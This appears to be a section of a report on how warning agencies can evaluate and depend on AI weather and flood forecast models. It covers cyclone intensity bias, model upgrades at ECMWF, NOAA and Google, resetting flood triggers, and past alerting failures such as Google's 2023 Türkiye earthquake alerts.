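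The reasons AI models underestimate cyclone intensity are reasonably well understood. The grid is too coarse to capture a storm's core, the reanalysis used for training shows cyclones as weaker than they were, and the training method encourages smoothing. Google reduced the problem by adding records of past hurricane intensities to its training data. Allen and colleagues instead corrected AIFS's forecasts after they were produced, using a fairly simple program that estimates the error from the forecast itself. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model, built the program in a few hours under one scientist's direction. The program cut the average error to 10.8 knots, close to the 10.2 knots of Google's model.

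So a large error can be easy to fix once someone has measured it, at least when the model is open. Rapid intensification remains hard to forecast. When it occurred, the corrected model's forecasts were still about 20 knots too low on average, as were the official forecasts, and Google's were 23 knots too low. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026, but only for its single AI forecast. Forecasters rely more on the ensemble, which still underestimated storm strength that season.

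### Other extremes, and rain over Africa

For other hazards, the results depend on the event and the region. McGovern and colleagues tested AIFS, Google's older GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's physics-based model. In the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, only AIFS predicted the peak temperature better than the physics-based model at every lead time, and no AI model predicted the night-time lows better. Those lows matter because people can die when they cannot cool down overnight. In severe freezes, all the AI models predicted the lowest temperatures poorly at long lead times. Their wind errors for cyclones making landfall were larger than the physics-based model's throughout the Eastern Hemisphere. Newer models may do better, but an agency cannot assume so without testing them.

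Many African weather services cannot afford to run a detailed physics-based model, so evidence on rainfall there is especially relevant. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared three Google DeepMind models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They recalibrated every model against past rainfall, then calculated the CRPS. For the two models they mapped in detail, FGN and GraphCast, the median improvement in CRPS was about 5%.

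That figure is the median over only the grid squares where the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level. With one of the three rainfall datasets, only about a quarter of squares passed that test for forecasts of one to five days, and fewer did at longer range. The median gain over all squares may well be smaller. The figure also describes forecasts after recalibration, so a weather service that uses the raw output should not expect the same benefit.

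The gain also varied by region. Around Cameroon and Gabon, one-day forecasts for the main West African rainy season improved by more than 15%, but the advantage fell to 2–5% at longer lead times. In the Congo Basin, it stayed at 3–5%. The AI models had no clear advantage in rainy areas above 2,000 metres. Africa has few rain gauges, and the three datasets give different rainfall amounts, so part of the variation may come from the observations.

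Nath and colleagues did not test extreme rain separately. They expect the gains to hold for heavier rain, but they acknowledge that other studies of extremes have reached mixed conclusions. A 5% better score over all rainy days is useful to farmers, but a flood agency cannot use it to work out how many dangerous storms the model would have missed. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the work and had no role in the design or analysis.

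The study also warns that some training and test years overlap. Google fine-tuned its models on data from 2016 to 2022, and part of the evaluation uses 2020 to 2022. A model tested on weather from its training data may look better than it will in service. The researchers therefore used only 2024 and 2025 for the direct comparison with ECMWF. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues restricted their comparison to 2024 for the same reason, and accepted that one year contains few extreme events.

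This problem will get worse as suppliers train on more recent data. An agency could ask the supplier to keep some years out of training, but a commercial supplier has little reason to leave out its newest data. Nath and colleagues recommend testing forecasts in real time instead. If an agency stores each forecast when it arrives and scores it later, the model cannot have trained on the outcome, but the agency has to wait for the weather to occur before it can score the forecast.

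### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a flood model has had a hit rate of 80%, and the agency wants to know if it has fallen to 60%. The agency accepts a 5% risk of raising the alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 60%. The usual approximation for the number of floods it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² = 28.6

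This rounds up to 29 floods. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting the fall. Because floods come in whole numbers, the agency should check the result with exact binomial probabilities. With 29 floods, it should raise the alarm if the model misses ten or more. This rule gives a false alarm 4.9% of the time and detects the fall 78.5% of the time, slightly short of the target. The agency needs 35 floods to reach 80%.

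At a site that floods every other year, it takes 58 years to record 29 floods. A hundred sites that each flood once in five years together have 20 floods a year, so recording 29 takes about a year and a half. Any agency with a few dozen sites will therefore have to pool results across them, and a small country may have to pool its results with its neighbours'.

Pooling has two drawbacks. One storm can flood many towns, and a model that gets the storm wrong misses all of them at once. If floods come in groups of five and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the agency needs about three times as many floods, or 87. Pooling can also hide a local failure, because a model that has stopped working on five rivers out of a hundred will barely change the overall hit rate.

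The size of the decline matters even more. On the same approximation, detecting a fall from 80% to 40% takes eight floods, but detecting a fall to 70% takes 109. Only observed floods count, and on a river without a gauge, a missed flood enters the statistics only if someone reports it. The count also has to start again when the supplier changes the model or when its inputs change, as they did when ECMWF upgraded its system in May 2026.

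An agency can spot trouble earlier by tracking the model's daily errors in rainfall or river level, which provide hundreds of results a year. It could also check forecasts of smaller rises in the river, below the danger level. These checks should catch a broken data feed or a new bias within weeks. They cannot show that the model still predicts the worst floods, for the same reasons that average scores are misleading, so the agency still needs to count hits and misses, even though they accumulate slowly.

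### What forecasters add

If statistics take years to reveal a problem, a forecaster who notices something odd on the day is a valuable safeguard. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett says lives would be at greater risk without experts to interpret the models. He also says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but in 2025 Google's model predicted track better than the official forecast at most lead times.

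Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 forecasters' official predictions detected more cases of rapid intensification, or sudden strengthening, than the models in the comparison, and had a higher critical success index. But Google's model was available only in 2025. Its ensemble did well that year at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead and poorly at shorter range, when forecasters can draw on fresh aircraft and satellite data.

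Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, tried to measure what forecasters contribute through their written reasoning. They gave a machine-learning model 13 standard measurements and the text of the Hurricane Center's discussions of storms since 2002, the same kind of note that Papin wrote about Melissa. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the text reduced the average error in 24-hour wind forecasts by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

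The study suggests that forecasters write down useful information that the 13 measurements leave out. That information should not all be credited to human judgment, because the Center publishes each discussion at least three hours after the time of the measurements, and the text may contain newer observations. The discussions also summarise what other models predict.

The study ends in 2023, before forecasters began using Google's model, so it cannot show what they add now. They now have less reason to overrule the model because its track forecasts are, on average, better than their own.

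A better model could then lead to worse warnings. Suppose an old model misses 10 floods in 100 and forecasters catch six of those, so 96 floods get a warning. If a new model misses only six, but forecasters trust it and catch just one of those, 95 floods get a warning.

These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measured whether forecasters defer to AI models too readily. An agency could test this by asking forecasters to write down a first forecast before they see the model's output, then comparing that forecast, the model's output and the final warning with the outcome. It could also record each time a forecaster overrules the model. If the overrides stop, the agency should find out whether the model has become very good or nobody is checking it.

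### Tampered observations

A forecast can also go wrong because someone has interfered with the measurements it uses. In April 2026 the weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport recorded suspicious temperature spikes on two days. People who had bet on high temperatures in an online prediction market won money, including one person who won $20,000. Authorities suspect tampering. Members of a French climate association noticed the anomalies by chance.

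False readings from one thermometer are unlikely to spoil a global forecast, because weather centres compare each measurement with nearby stations and with their own model's forecast. That protection is weaker where stations are scarce. It could also weaken if AI models start to forecast directly from raw observations, which ECMWF researchers are exploring, because this would skip the step that filters out implausible readings.

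False readings can distort verification too. If someone interferes with a river gauge, a correct flood warning may be recorded as a false alarm. An agency that depends on a single gauge to decide whether a flood happened should have a second way to check, even if only a phone call to someone who lives by the river.

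## What happens when the model or its inputs change

When a warning authority tests a model, the results apply only to the version tested and the kind of analysis it started from. Afterwards, the supplier can release a new version or, as Google's terms allow, withdraw the service. A weather centre can change the analysis that the model starts from, and someone can change the processing that comes after the model, such as a program that corrects its rainfall forecasts.

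Users notice a withdrawal at once because the data stop, and they can usually spot a new version by its number. A change in the analysis is the hardest to notice because the model keeps its name and version number and its forecasts still arrive on time, though they may be worse. All four changes happened at ECMWF on 12 May 2026. ECMWF had measured the effects beforehand, which makes this the best-documented case so far.

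### The ECMWF upgrade of May 2026

ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), produces the analysis from which AIFS and many outside AI models start. On 12 May ECMWF replaced IFS version 49r1 with version 50r1, which has a new ocean and sea-ice model and uses more temperature measurements from near the ground. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that most of the new version's surface forecasts improved by 1–4%, though the ensemble's temperature forecasts for the tropics got 1–5% worse.

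Since 2023 ECMWF had also run several outside AI models as an experiment and published charts of their forecasts. By early 2026 there were four: Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes how ECMWF tested these four and AIFS v1.1 before the upgrade. For dates from 21 January to 20 March 2026, it started each model once from the old analysis and once from a pre-release version of the new one, without changing the models between the two sets of runs.

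GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1 performed worse with the new analysis, and GraphCast declined the most. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet barely changed, and the IFS improved. GraphCast's six-day forecasts for the air about 1.5 kilometres above north-eastern Europe and Russia were colder and less accurate than before. The researchers suspect that the new treatment of sea ice is the cause. GraphCast's average bias over the whole northern hemisphere hardly changed, so a user who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

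ECMWF scored the upper-air forecasts from each analysis against that same analysis, so some of the difference may come from the change in reference data. But it scored the surface forecasts against weather stations, and those results were similar, if noisier. The bigger limitation is that the test covered only two winter months, which gives little evidence about summer. One user on ECMWF's forum wanted to repeat the test for a northern summer but could find no data from the new analysis before November 2025.

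### Why fine-tuned models lost accuracy

Developers generally train these models on about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF made with the 2016 version of the IFS. They then fine-tune some of the models on more recent live analyses. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS v1.1 on live analyses from January 2016 to January 2023. All three models that got worse had been fine-tuned.

In the earlier example, the live analysis is half a degree warmer over tropical seas than the reanalysis. After fine-tuning, the model subtracts that half degree. If an upgrade then removes the difference, the model still subtracts half a degree and in effect starts too cold. A model trained only on the reanalysis makes no such correction, so in this simple case the upgrade would improve its forecasts. The real upgrade changed many variables in different directions, which may be why the accuracy of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet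 changed little.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues still consider fine-tuning key to the best possible forecasts. Their test measured how much each model changed, not which was most accurate. A fine-tuned model that has lost some accuracy may still beat one that was never fine-tuned.

### How ECMWF retrained its own model

Because the existing AIFS did worse with the new analysis, ECMWF had to replace the IFS and the AIFS on the same day. It had five months of prototype data from the new IFS to train the new AIFS on. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, tried two methods. The first added a final round of fine-tuning on the prototype data alone. Depending on the training settings, the model either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn the new analysis. The second method, mixing the prototype data with older live analyses, worked better, and ECMWF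 used it for AIFS v2.

With the new analysis, AIFS v2 was clearly better than v1.1. It is less clear whether users were better off than before the upgrade. Forecasts from v2 were less smoothed than those v1.1 had made from the old analysis, but some average errors were slightly larger. ECMWF thinks the trade-off is worthwhile, and many warning authorities would probably agree, because smoothing hides dangerous winds.

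The main exception was the Arctic, where errors in air temperature two metres above the surface grew by up to 30%. The new IFS represents snow on sea ice better, which changes the temperature of the air just above it, and AIFS had not fully learned the new pattern. The practical loss was probably smaller than 30%, since ECMWF measured the errors against an analysis that had itself changed. The decline was less evident against observations, though few weather stations stand on sea ice. Chantry and colleagues expect AIFS v3 to do better once they have more data covering more of the year. They also say this upgrade shifted the biases more than a typical one does, so later upgrades may cause less trouble.

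### Why ECMWF stopped running the outside models

ECMWF stopped running all four outside models on 12 May, including the two that the upgrade had barely affected. The loss of accuracy prompted the decision, but there were other reasons. Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not forecast rain, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had since produced newer models. The German, Canadian and US weather services had also begun publishing their own AI forecasts, so ECMWF no longer had to run outside models to give users a range of AI forecasts.

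One of the suggested alternatives, NOAA's AIGFS, is closely related to a model that ECMWF dropped. NOAA made AIGFS by fine-tuning GraphCast on its own analysis, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. Since NOAA controls both the model and the analysis, it can upgrade them together, as ECMWF did. It may soon have to, because the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-29* (2026) proposed moving NOAA's global forecast model and analysis from version 16 to version 17.

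Anyone who relied on the charts of the outside models can still run those models from ECMWF's open data, because the developers published the model files. When Google withdrew its own GraphCast forecasts in July 2026, users had the same option. But Google does not list WeatherNext 3 among its open models, so if it withdrew that model's forecasts, users would have to switch to a different model.

### How much notice ECMWF gave

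ECMWF announced the upgrade on 10 September 2025, eight months before the switch. On 19 February 2026 it began a "release candidate phase", in which it ran the new IFS alongside the old one and gave users the new forecasts to test. Users with access to the test system could check their data feeds and then press a button marked "Ready to Migrate" (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). ECMWF staff set up the tests for smaller users. ECMWF did not allow anyone to use the test forecasts in operations. A week and a half before the switch, it stopped accepting changes to users' data orders.

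ECMWF advised users to look only at AIFS v2 test data from 14 April onwards, because earlier data might not be representative. That left them four weeks to test the AI model, compared with nearly twelve for the IFS. An agency can find out in four weeks whether its software still works, but it is unlikely to see enough floods in that time to find out whether its warnings are still reliable.

ECMWF told users in its final notice, *Confirmation* (2026), that the upgrade could "critically impact your processing chains". Some faults still occurred, as users reported in ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (2026). For about a day, the grid in the open AIFS files started at a different longitude. A program that found Dhaka by its position in the file, instead of by its coordinates, would have read the weather over the Gulf of Mexico. The AIFS ensemble averages beyond ten days were missing until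 ECMWF regenerated them. One user's download speed fell from 15 megabytes a second to 0.4, and another received the physics-based ensemble about 20 minutes later than before.

ECMWF also keeps public lists of known faults in its models. The most instructive entry in ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* concerns false rain. At certain points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, the first operational AIFS predicted rain day after day under clear skies. Usually it was a millimetre or two, but it could reach 25 millimetres, enough to set off a low rainfall trigger. ECMWF traced the fault to the training, which had given soil moisture too much weight. It cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The corrected version came out on 27 August 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), six months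 after the faulty one. (The list of known faults gives July.)

Even ECMWF does not always announce changes in time. It made an emergency correction to the IFS soil moisture fields on 14 May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025).

### NOAA's change notices

NOAA gave no advance notice when it upgraded AIGFS to version 1.1. The National Weather Service issued *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) at 19:20 UTC on 27 July, and the change applied from that day's 12:00 UTC run. NOAA had changed how the training penalises errors and had fine-tuned the model on four years of its own analyses. According to the notice, the upgrade should improve forecasts of rain and cyclone intensity, but an agency with a trigger based on AIGFS storm winds had no chance to compare the new values with the old beforehand.

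The National Weather Service's *National Public Information Statements and Service Change Notices* (2024) generally requires minimum notice periods so that users can adapt and test their software. Staff who cannot meet them need a waiver. But no minimum applies to changes that require no action by users, and critical operational needs override the rules, particularly for model guidance. The AIGFS notice gives no reason for its timing. Perhaps the Weather Service judged that users did not have to act because their software would still read the files. If so, it overlooked triggers, which can stop working when forecast values change even if the software runs perfectly. Under the same rules, changes should not take effect on the day after a weekend, but 27 July was a Monday.

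NOAA gives more warning of some other changes. In December 2025 it announced that it would close a data download service 83 days later. It gave the public a month to comment on version 17 of its global model, and consulted separately on the forecast products it planned to drop.

### What Google told WeatherNext users

Google's warning that WeatherNext 2 might lose accuracy refers to ECMWF's "planned" upgrade, so Google probably wrote it shortly before 12 May. Google also said it was considering a version 2.1. By September it had removed the mention of 2.1 from the page and was recommending a move to WeatherNext 3, released on 31 August. So for 16 weeks, including the first half of the Atlantic hurricane season, users of the standard feed had no version trained on the new analysis. Google did not say how large the loss was or where it occurred, and its release notes have no entry for the change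 in May.

| WeatherNext version | Released | Forecasts | Trained on the new analysis? | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | November 2023 | Single forecast, 6-hour steps | No sign of it | Withdrawn 29 July |
| Gen | December 2024 | 50 members, 12-hour steps | No sign of it | Withdrawn 29 July |
| 2 | June 2025 | 64 members, 6-hour steps | No | Available |
| 3 | August 2026 | 64 members, 1-hour steps | Yes, about five months | Recommended |

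Google DeepMind gives two end dates for WeatherNext 2's training data, the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but under either date the model was not trained on the new analysis. WeatherNext 3 was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, including ECMWF's pre-release data from 20 January onwards. Google says WeatherNext 3 is "not affected" by the upgrade. That seems too confident, because ECMWF also had about five months of the new data, and its own model, AIFS v2, still got much worse in the Arctic. WeatherNext 3's training data from the new analysis also covers only the start of a northern summer and no autumn.

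WeatherNext 2's accuracy does not seem to have collapsed. Google DeepMind compared live forecasts from several models between 1 July and 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 2 was about as accurate as ECMWF's retrained AIFS ensemble on temperature and slightly more accurate on wind, though AIFS did well against it on rain. The comparison does not show how much accuracy WeatherNext 2 had lost. To measure that, Google would have to start the model from both analyses, as ECMWF did with GraphCast.

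An agency that moves to WeatherNext 3 gets a model trained on the current analysis, but it also has to adjust to a new version. Google DeepMind found small, consistent improvements in forecasts of storm track and intensity. It also found that the ensemble members tend to differ too little in storm strength and size, and that this problem is worse than in WeatherNext 2. A trigger based on the share of members that reach hurricane strength may therefore need a different threshold. The published tests of how well the model predicts particular amounts of rain stop at 4 millimetres in six hours, far below what causes most floods.

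Google has also renamed several variables, so "2m_temperature" is now "temperature_2m". This will break some programs, but someone will notice the failure. Google still offers WeatherNext 2, so an agency can compare it with the new version on the same storms before switching.

### Resetting a flood trigger

Suppose an agency warns a town when the forecast flow in its river reaches 1,000 cubic metres per second. For a coming flood, the old version of the model would have forecast 1,050. The new version's forecasts are 10% lower, so it forecasts 945 and the agency issues no warning, although the river will rise just as high.

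The agency can fix this if it has the new version's forecasts for past years. Suppose it chose 1,000 because the old version's forecasts had reached that level in four of the past 20 years, the same years the town flooded. The table shows the highest forecast in each of those four years and in the worst year without a flood.

| Year | Did the town flood? | Old version (m³/s) | New version (m³/s) |
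|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1,300 | 1,170 |
| B | Yes | 1,180 | 1,062 |
| C | Yes | 1,060 | 954 |
| D | Yes | 1,000 | 900 |
| E | No | 940 | 846 |

With the trigger still at 1,000, the new version would have led to warnings in only two of the four flood years. A trigger of 900 would have led to warnings in all four, and still no false alarm in year E. The coming flood is forecast at 945, which is above the new trigger, so the warning goes out. Only the forecast trigger should change. If the agency also warns when a river gauge measures 1,000, that level must stay the same, because the river has not changed.

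A new version rarely changes every forecast by the same percentage. It may be 10% lower for one flood and 25% lower for another. Resetting the trigger can't fix this if the new version is worse at telling flood years from dry ones. If its forecast for year C were 820, below the 846 for the dry year, the agency would have to either miss that flood or accept a false alarm in the dry year.

An upgrade can improve flood forecasts on one river and worsen them on another. *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* compared two versions of GloFAS, the public European flood model, on past forecasts for Bangladesh from 1999 to 2018. The older version was better on the Brahmaputra, especially for small and medium floods. The newer one detected more floods of those sizes on the Ganges. A Bangladeshi agency would have had good reason to want both versions, but it could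 use both only if the supplier kept the old one running.

### Who has to supply the past forecasts

When the public supplier of GloFAS upgraded the system to version 2.1 in November 2019, it also published new forecasts for past dates and revised its flood thresholds, as Zsoter, Harrigan and colleagues report in *New products for the Global Flood Awareness System*. The forecasts covered 1998 to 2017, and the thresholds marked floods expected every 2, 5 and 20 years. The supplier had also introduced version numbers at users' request, so that they could trace which version had produced a forecast. This mattered to aid organisations because the Uganda Red Cross and a UN emergency fund in Bangladesh had both used GloFAS forecasts to trigger aid.

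Only the supplier can run a closed commercial model, so only the supplier can produce its past forecasts. Google offers WeatherNext 3 forecasts from 2024 onwards. If a town floods once in five years on average, a three-year archive has about an even chance of containing no flood there. An agency should also ask which version produced the archive. If the current version did, the archive overlaps with the training data, so the past forecasts would look better than future ones and the agency might set the trigger too high.

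If a model's weights are open, an agency can test a new version on past events itself, but it can't test a change to the ECMWF analyses the model starts from in the same way. Running the model from ECMWF's live analyses of 2018 shows only how it behaves with the 2018 IFS. To see how the May 2026 upgrade would affect forecasts of past floods, the agency would need analyses of those floods made with the new IFS, which only ECMWF can produce.

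ECMWF's next reanalysis, ERA6, may help. ECMWF makes it with IFS version 49r2, and version 50r1 contains all the scientific changes in 49r2 and others. Past forecasts started from ERA6 should therefore resemble today's forecasts more closely than those started from ERA5. Until an agency has such data, it could lower its trigger and accept more false alarms, or require a second model before it decides not to warn.

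### When corrections no longer fit

Many agencies correct a model's output before using it, and those corrections can go out of date just as triggers can. ECMWF's experimental product ecPoint turns the average rainfall forecast for a grid square into the range of amounts a single rain gauge there might record. It relies heavily on the share of rain that the IFS labels as convective, meaning rain from showers and thunderstorms.

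In version 50r1, ECMWF changed what counts as convective rain. The part of the model that handles convection now normally passes 40% of its rain and snow to another part, so high convective shares have become much rarer. ECMWF had to rebuild ecPoint, which now sorts forecasts into about 1,400 weather types instead of 400 (ECMWF, 2026). An agency with its own similar program would have to rebuild it too, but might not realise this because the convective rain field looks the same in the data.

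A better model can produce worse warnings if nobody updates the correction applied to its forecasts. Allen and colleagues corrected AIFS's cyclone winds with a program trained on AIFS forecasts for 2016 to 2024. In the 2025 test, the uncorrected winds were about 29 knots too weak on average. Suppose a new version of AIFS forecasts winds that are only 15 knots too weak, but a simple correction still adds 29. The corrected winds would be 14 knots too strong, and some tropical storms would appear as hurricanes. The actual program adjusts each forecast separately, so its error might be smaller, but it should still be retrained whenever AIFS changes.

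### When public observations disappear

Google and ECMWF decide when to change their own systems, but neither controls most of the measurements those systems need. An official at NOAA's modelling centre told CBS News that much of the skill of AI models comes from training on analyses. Those analyses depend on observations from satellites, weather balloons, ships and ground stations. WeatherNext 3 also takes in live satellite images. Google DeepMind trained it on data from roughly 5,000 airport weather stations and 15,000 stations in regional networks, and on roughly 3,000 ship and buoy reports an hour.

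If a government closes a weather balloon station, the analysis for that region relies more on the weather centre's previous forecast and becomes less certain. Physics-based and AI models share that analysis, so a forecaster who compares several models may see them agree when all are wrong. Later, developers have fewer measurements for training models, and agencies have fewer for checking forecasts. Sparse data led to strong biases in Google DeepMind's station-based forecasts for places such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The company reduced these biases by filling the gaps with values from analyses, which works only if the analyses for those places are good.

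Some data losses come with enough warning to prepare. In the May upgrade, ECMWF also adapted its wildfire system to the expected loss of data from MODIS, an ageing satellite instrument. Other data gaps cause smaller problems. When Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext 3, the final version of IMERG, a widely used NASA rainfall dataset, was available only up to September 2025, so DeepMind could not use it to check the model's rainfall forecasts for summer 2026.

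Political decisions are harder to plan for. OECD's *AI Weather Forecasts at Risk Due to US Data Cuts*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports experts' warnings that the Trump administration's cuts to weather and climate data collection could make NOAA's AI forecasts less reliable. The entry is an AI-written summary and records no harm, so it is weak evidence of how serious the problem is. But it is well understood how losing measurements makes forecasts worse, and this applies to AI models too.

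The US rules on change notices also apply when the National Weather Service moves a radar or a balloon station, so a foreign weather service can at least find out that the observations have changed. If observations are lost, it can watch its daily forecast errors for signs of declining accuracy and protect its own stations, which matter more as others close. Resetting a warning trigger cannot repair the loss, because the forecast no longer contains the missing information.

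## Outages, false alarms and missed warnings: what past failures show

As of December 2026, no public account seems to trace a failed warning to an AI weather or flood model. The nearest case is the flood of 4 July 2025 in central Texas. AI models and global physics-based models both missed the extreme rain. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI Couldn't Forecast the Texas Floods* (2025) said traditional models built for local detail did best. Since better forecasts existed, it would be hard to blame the AI models for any missing warning.

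This clean record is weak evidence that the models are safe. The Hurricane Center has used them for only two seasons, forecasters usually combine several models, and a missed flood on a river without a gauge might never be investigated.

AI has caused a smaller error in an official forecast. In January 2026 the National Weather Service office in Missoula posted a wind map showing Idaho towns that do not exist, including "Orangeotild", as Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'*. The wind forecast itself was not at fault. The agency confirmed that staff had used generative AI to draw the map, and the office deleted the post on the day the Washington Post asked about it.

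Better evidence comes from other warning systems that depend on a company: Google's earthquake alerts, two American alerting platforms, and the translation of US weather warnings. Only the translation service clearly relied on AI, and it stopped because a contract ran out, not because the AI made a mistake. The other cases show what can happen when an authority or the public depends on a supplier, whatever software it uses.

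### Who can do what after a failure

Handling a failure takes seven steps, and the warning authority can complete few of them alone when a company runs the model and holds its logs.

| Step | What the authority can do | What it needs the supplier for |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Notice late, missing or implausible forecasts | Finding errors inside the model or its servers |
| Switch to a fallback | Use another source, if one is ready | Restoring the service or an older version |
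| Correct the public message | Cancel or reword its own warning | Withdrawing alerts the company sent itself |
| Preserve records | Save forecasts as they arrived, and its own decisions | Saving the inputs, model files and server logs |
| Investigate | Compare the forecast with what happened | Rerunning the model, unless the weights are open |
| Publish the findings | Report on its own part | Disclosing what the logs show |
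| Compensate | Pay if the law or its own policy requires it | Paying if a contract or court requires it |

An agency can prepare for the fourth step cheaply. For each forecast, it should store the file, the arrival time, the model version, the trigger in force and the name of whoever decided whether to warn. The open licence on older WeatherNext data seems to allow such an archive. The agency can use the archive to show that a forecast was wrong, but rarely to find out why.

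### Google's earthquake alerts in Türkiye

Android phones contain a motion sensor that can pick up the first, weaker waves of an earthquake. Google's servers combine signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, and alert people before the stronger waves arrive. A "Be Aware" alert warns of light shaking, while a "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone. Google sends both to the public without going through an official forecaster.

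At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye. Google could have sent Take Action alerts to ten million people within about 160 kilometres, giving them up to 35 seconds to find safety. It sent 469, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Another half a million people got a quieter alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts for a second earthquake later that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

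Google's system estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times more energy, so the estimate understated the energy by a factor of at least 20,000. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes: the software analysed too short a stretch of shaking, many phones sent unreliable signals, and the weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which further disrupted detection. The system used conventional signal-processing rules, so this was not an AI failure.

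Journalists were the first outsiders to find the problem. The BBC spent months looking for someone who had received the stronger alert before the first earthquake, and found no one. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". Google did not publish the figures until July 2025, in a paper in *Science*, almost two and a half years after the earthquake. Elizabeth Reddy, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was frustrated that it had taken so long.

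Stogaitis (2025) was less frank in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, a blog post about the same paper. The post describes three earthquakes in which the alerts worked, including one in Türkiye in 2025, but leaves out the 2023 disaster. It also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. That is an improvement, but a median is a poor guide to errors in the rare, very large earthquakes that matter most, such as the 2023 disaster, when the estimate was off by about three magnitude units.

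Google changed the software and replayed the first earthquake. In the replay, the system produced ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. Those changes would have worked in 2023, but Google made them after studying that earthquake, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next one.

Two powerful earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026 were a fairer test of Google's alert system. Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system at Google, says in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that videos show alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. Anyone can check this by watching the videos, which are good evidence that many people got a useful warning. They cannot show how many people should have received one but did not, which was the problem in Türkiye.

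Google's earthquake warning system operates in 98 countries, many of which have no other, although Google describes it as a supplement to national systems. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the US, told the BBC he was concerned that some governments might not build their own system because Google already has one.

### A false earthquake in Brazil

At about 2:20 a.m. on 14 February 2025, Google's system sent people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro two false alerts for earthquakes under the sea, 55 kilometres from Ubatuba. Brazil's seismographic network recorded no earthquake. Its instruments can detect tremors below magnitude 2, so they would easily have detected one of the reported magnitude, 5.5. Sergio Fontes, who coordinates the network, suspected that Google had calibrated its system poorly for Brazil, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake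 announced by Google* (2025).

Brazilian officials could say that the alert was false, but only Google could stop the system from sending another. Google quickly switched the alerts off in Brazil and apologised, as Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* reports. Its explanation that activity off the coast had confused the system says little about why the alert failed.

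Two days after the alert, Google was still investigating, and the vice-president of the Brazilian Geophysical Society demanded answers in Brasil de Fato's *Inteligência artificial precisa de revisões humanas, alerta geofísico sobre alarme falso* (2025). The headline attributes the false alarm to AI, but The Decoder's description of the software suggests that AI was not the cause.

### The evacuation warning that went to all of Los Angeles County

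At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire to the whole county, nearly 10 million people. The county writes such alerts in Genasys software, which passes them to IPAWS, the federal system that delivers alerts to phones, radio and television. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, 2025), the software had failed to upload the outline of the evacuation area and did not notify staff that it was missing.

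Genasys uses an algorithm to draw alert areas that takes into account population, hazards and escape routes, CBS News reports in *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*. But the fault occurred later, when the software passed on the outline of the area, so the case illustrates dependence on a vendor rather than a failure of AI.

Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that staff saw nothing unusual while writing the message and noticed the error only once it was public. They cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. The next day the county began sending its alerts through the state's system. It returned to Genasys on 30 January, after the company had tested the software and added a warning for users who are about to alert the whole county.

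Even after cancelling the alert, the county did not fully control what people received. For days, phones kept showing old warnings, including some from other agencies. Emails obtained by ABC News for *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* show staff asking for help because nothing they had tried worked. At first, the problems were attributed to phone masts coming back online after losing power. Garcia's office later blamed the duplicates and delays on overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts that stayed active for too long.

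The county handled the immediate error well because it had sent the alert itself and had another way to send one. The investigation was less satisfactory because Genasys could not reproduce the fault. Genasys traced the error to a new version of its user interface and believed that a network disruption had stopped the upload. It later described the incident as "a breakdown in alert targeting" in a complex environment, and complained that the investigation had left out how much its software had sped up evacuation notices.

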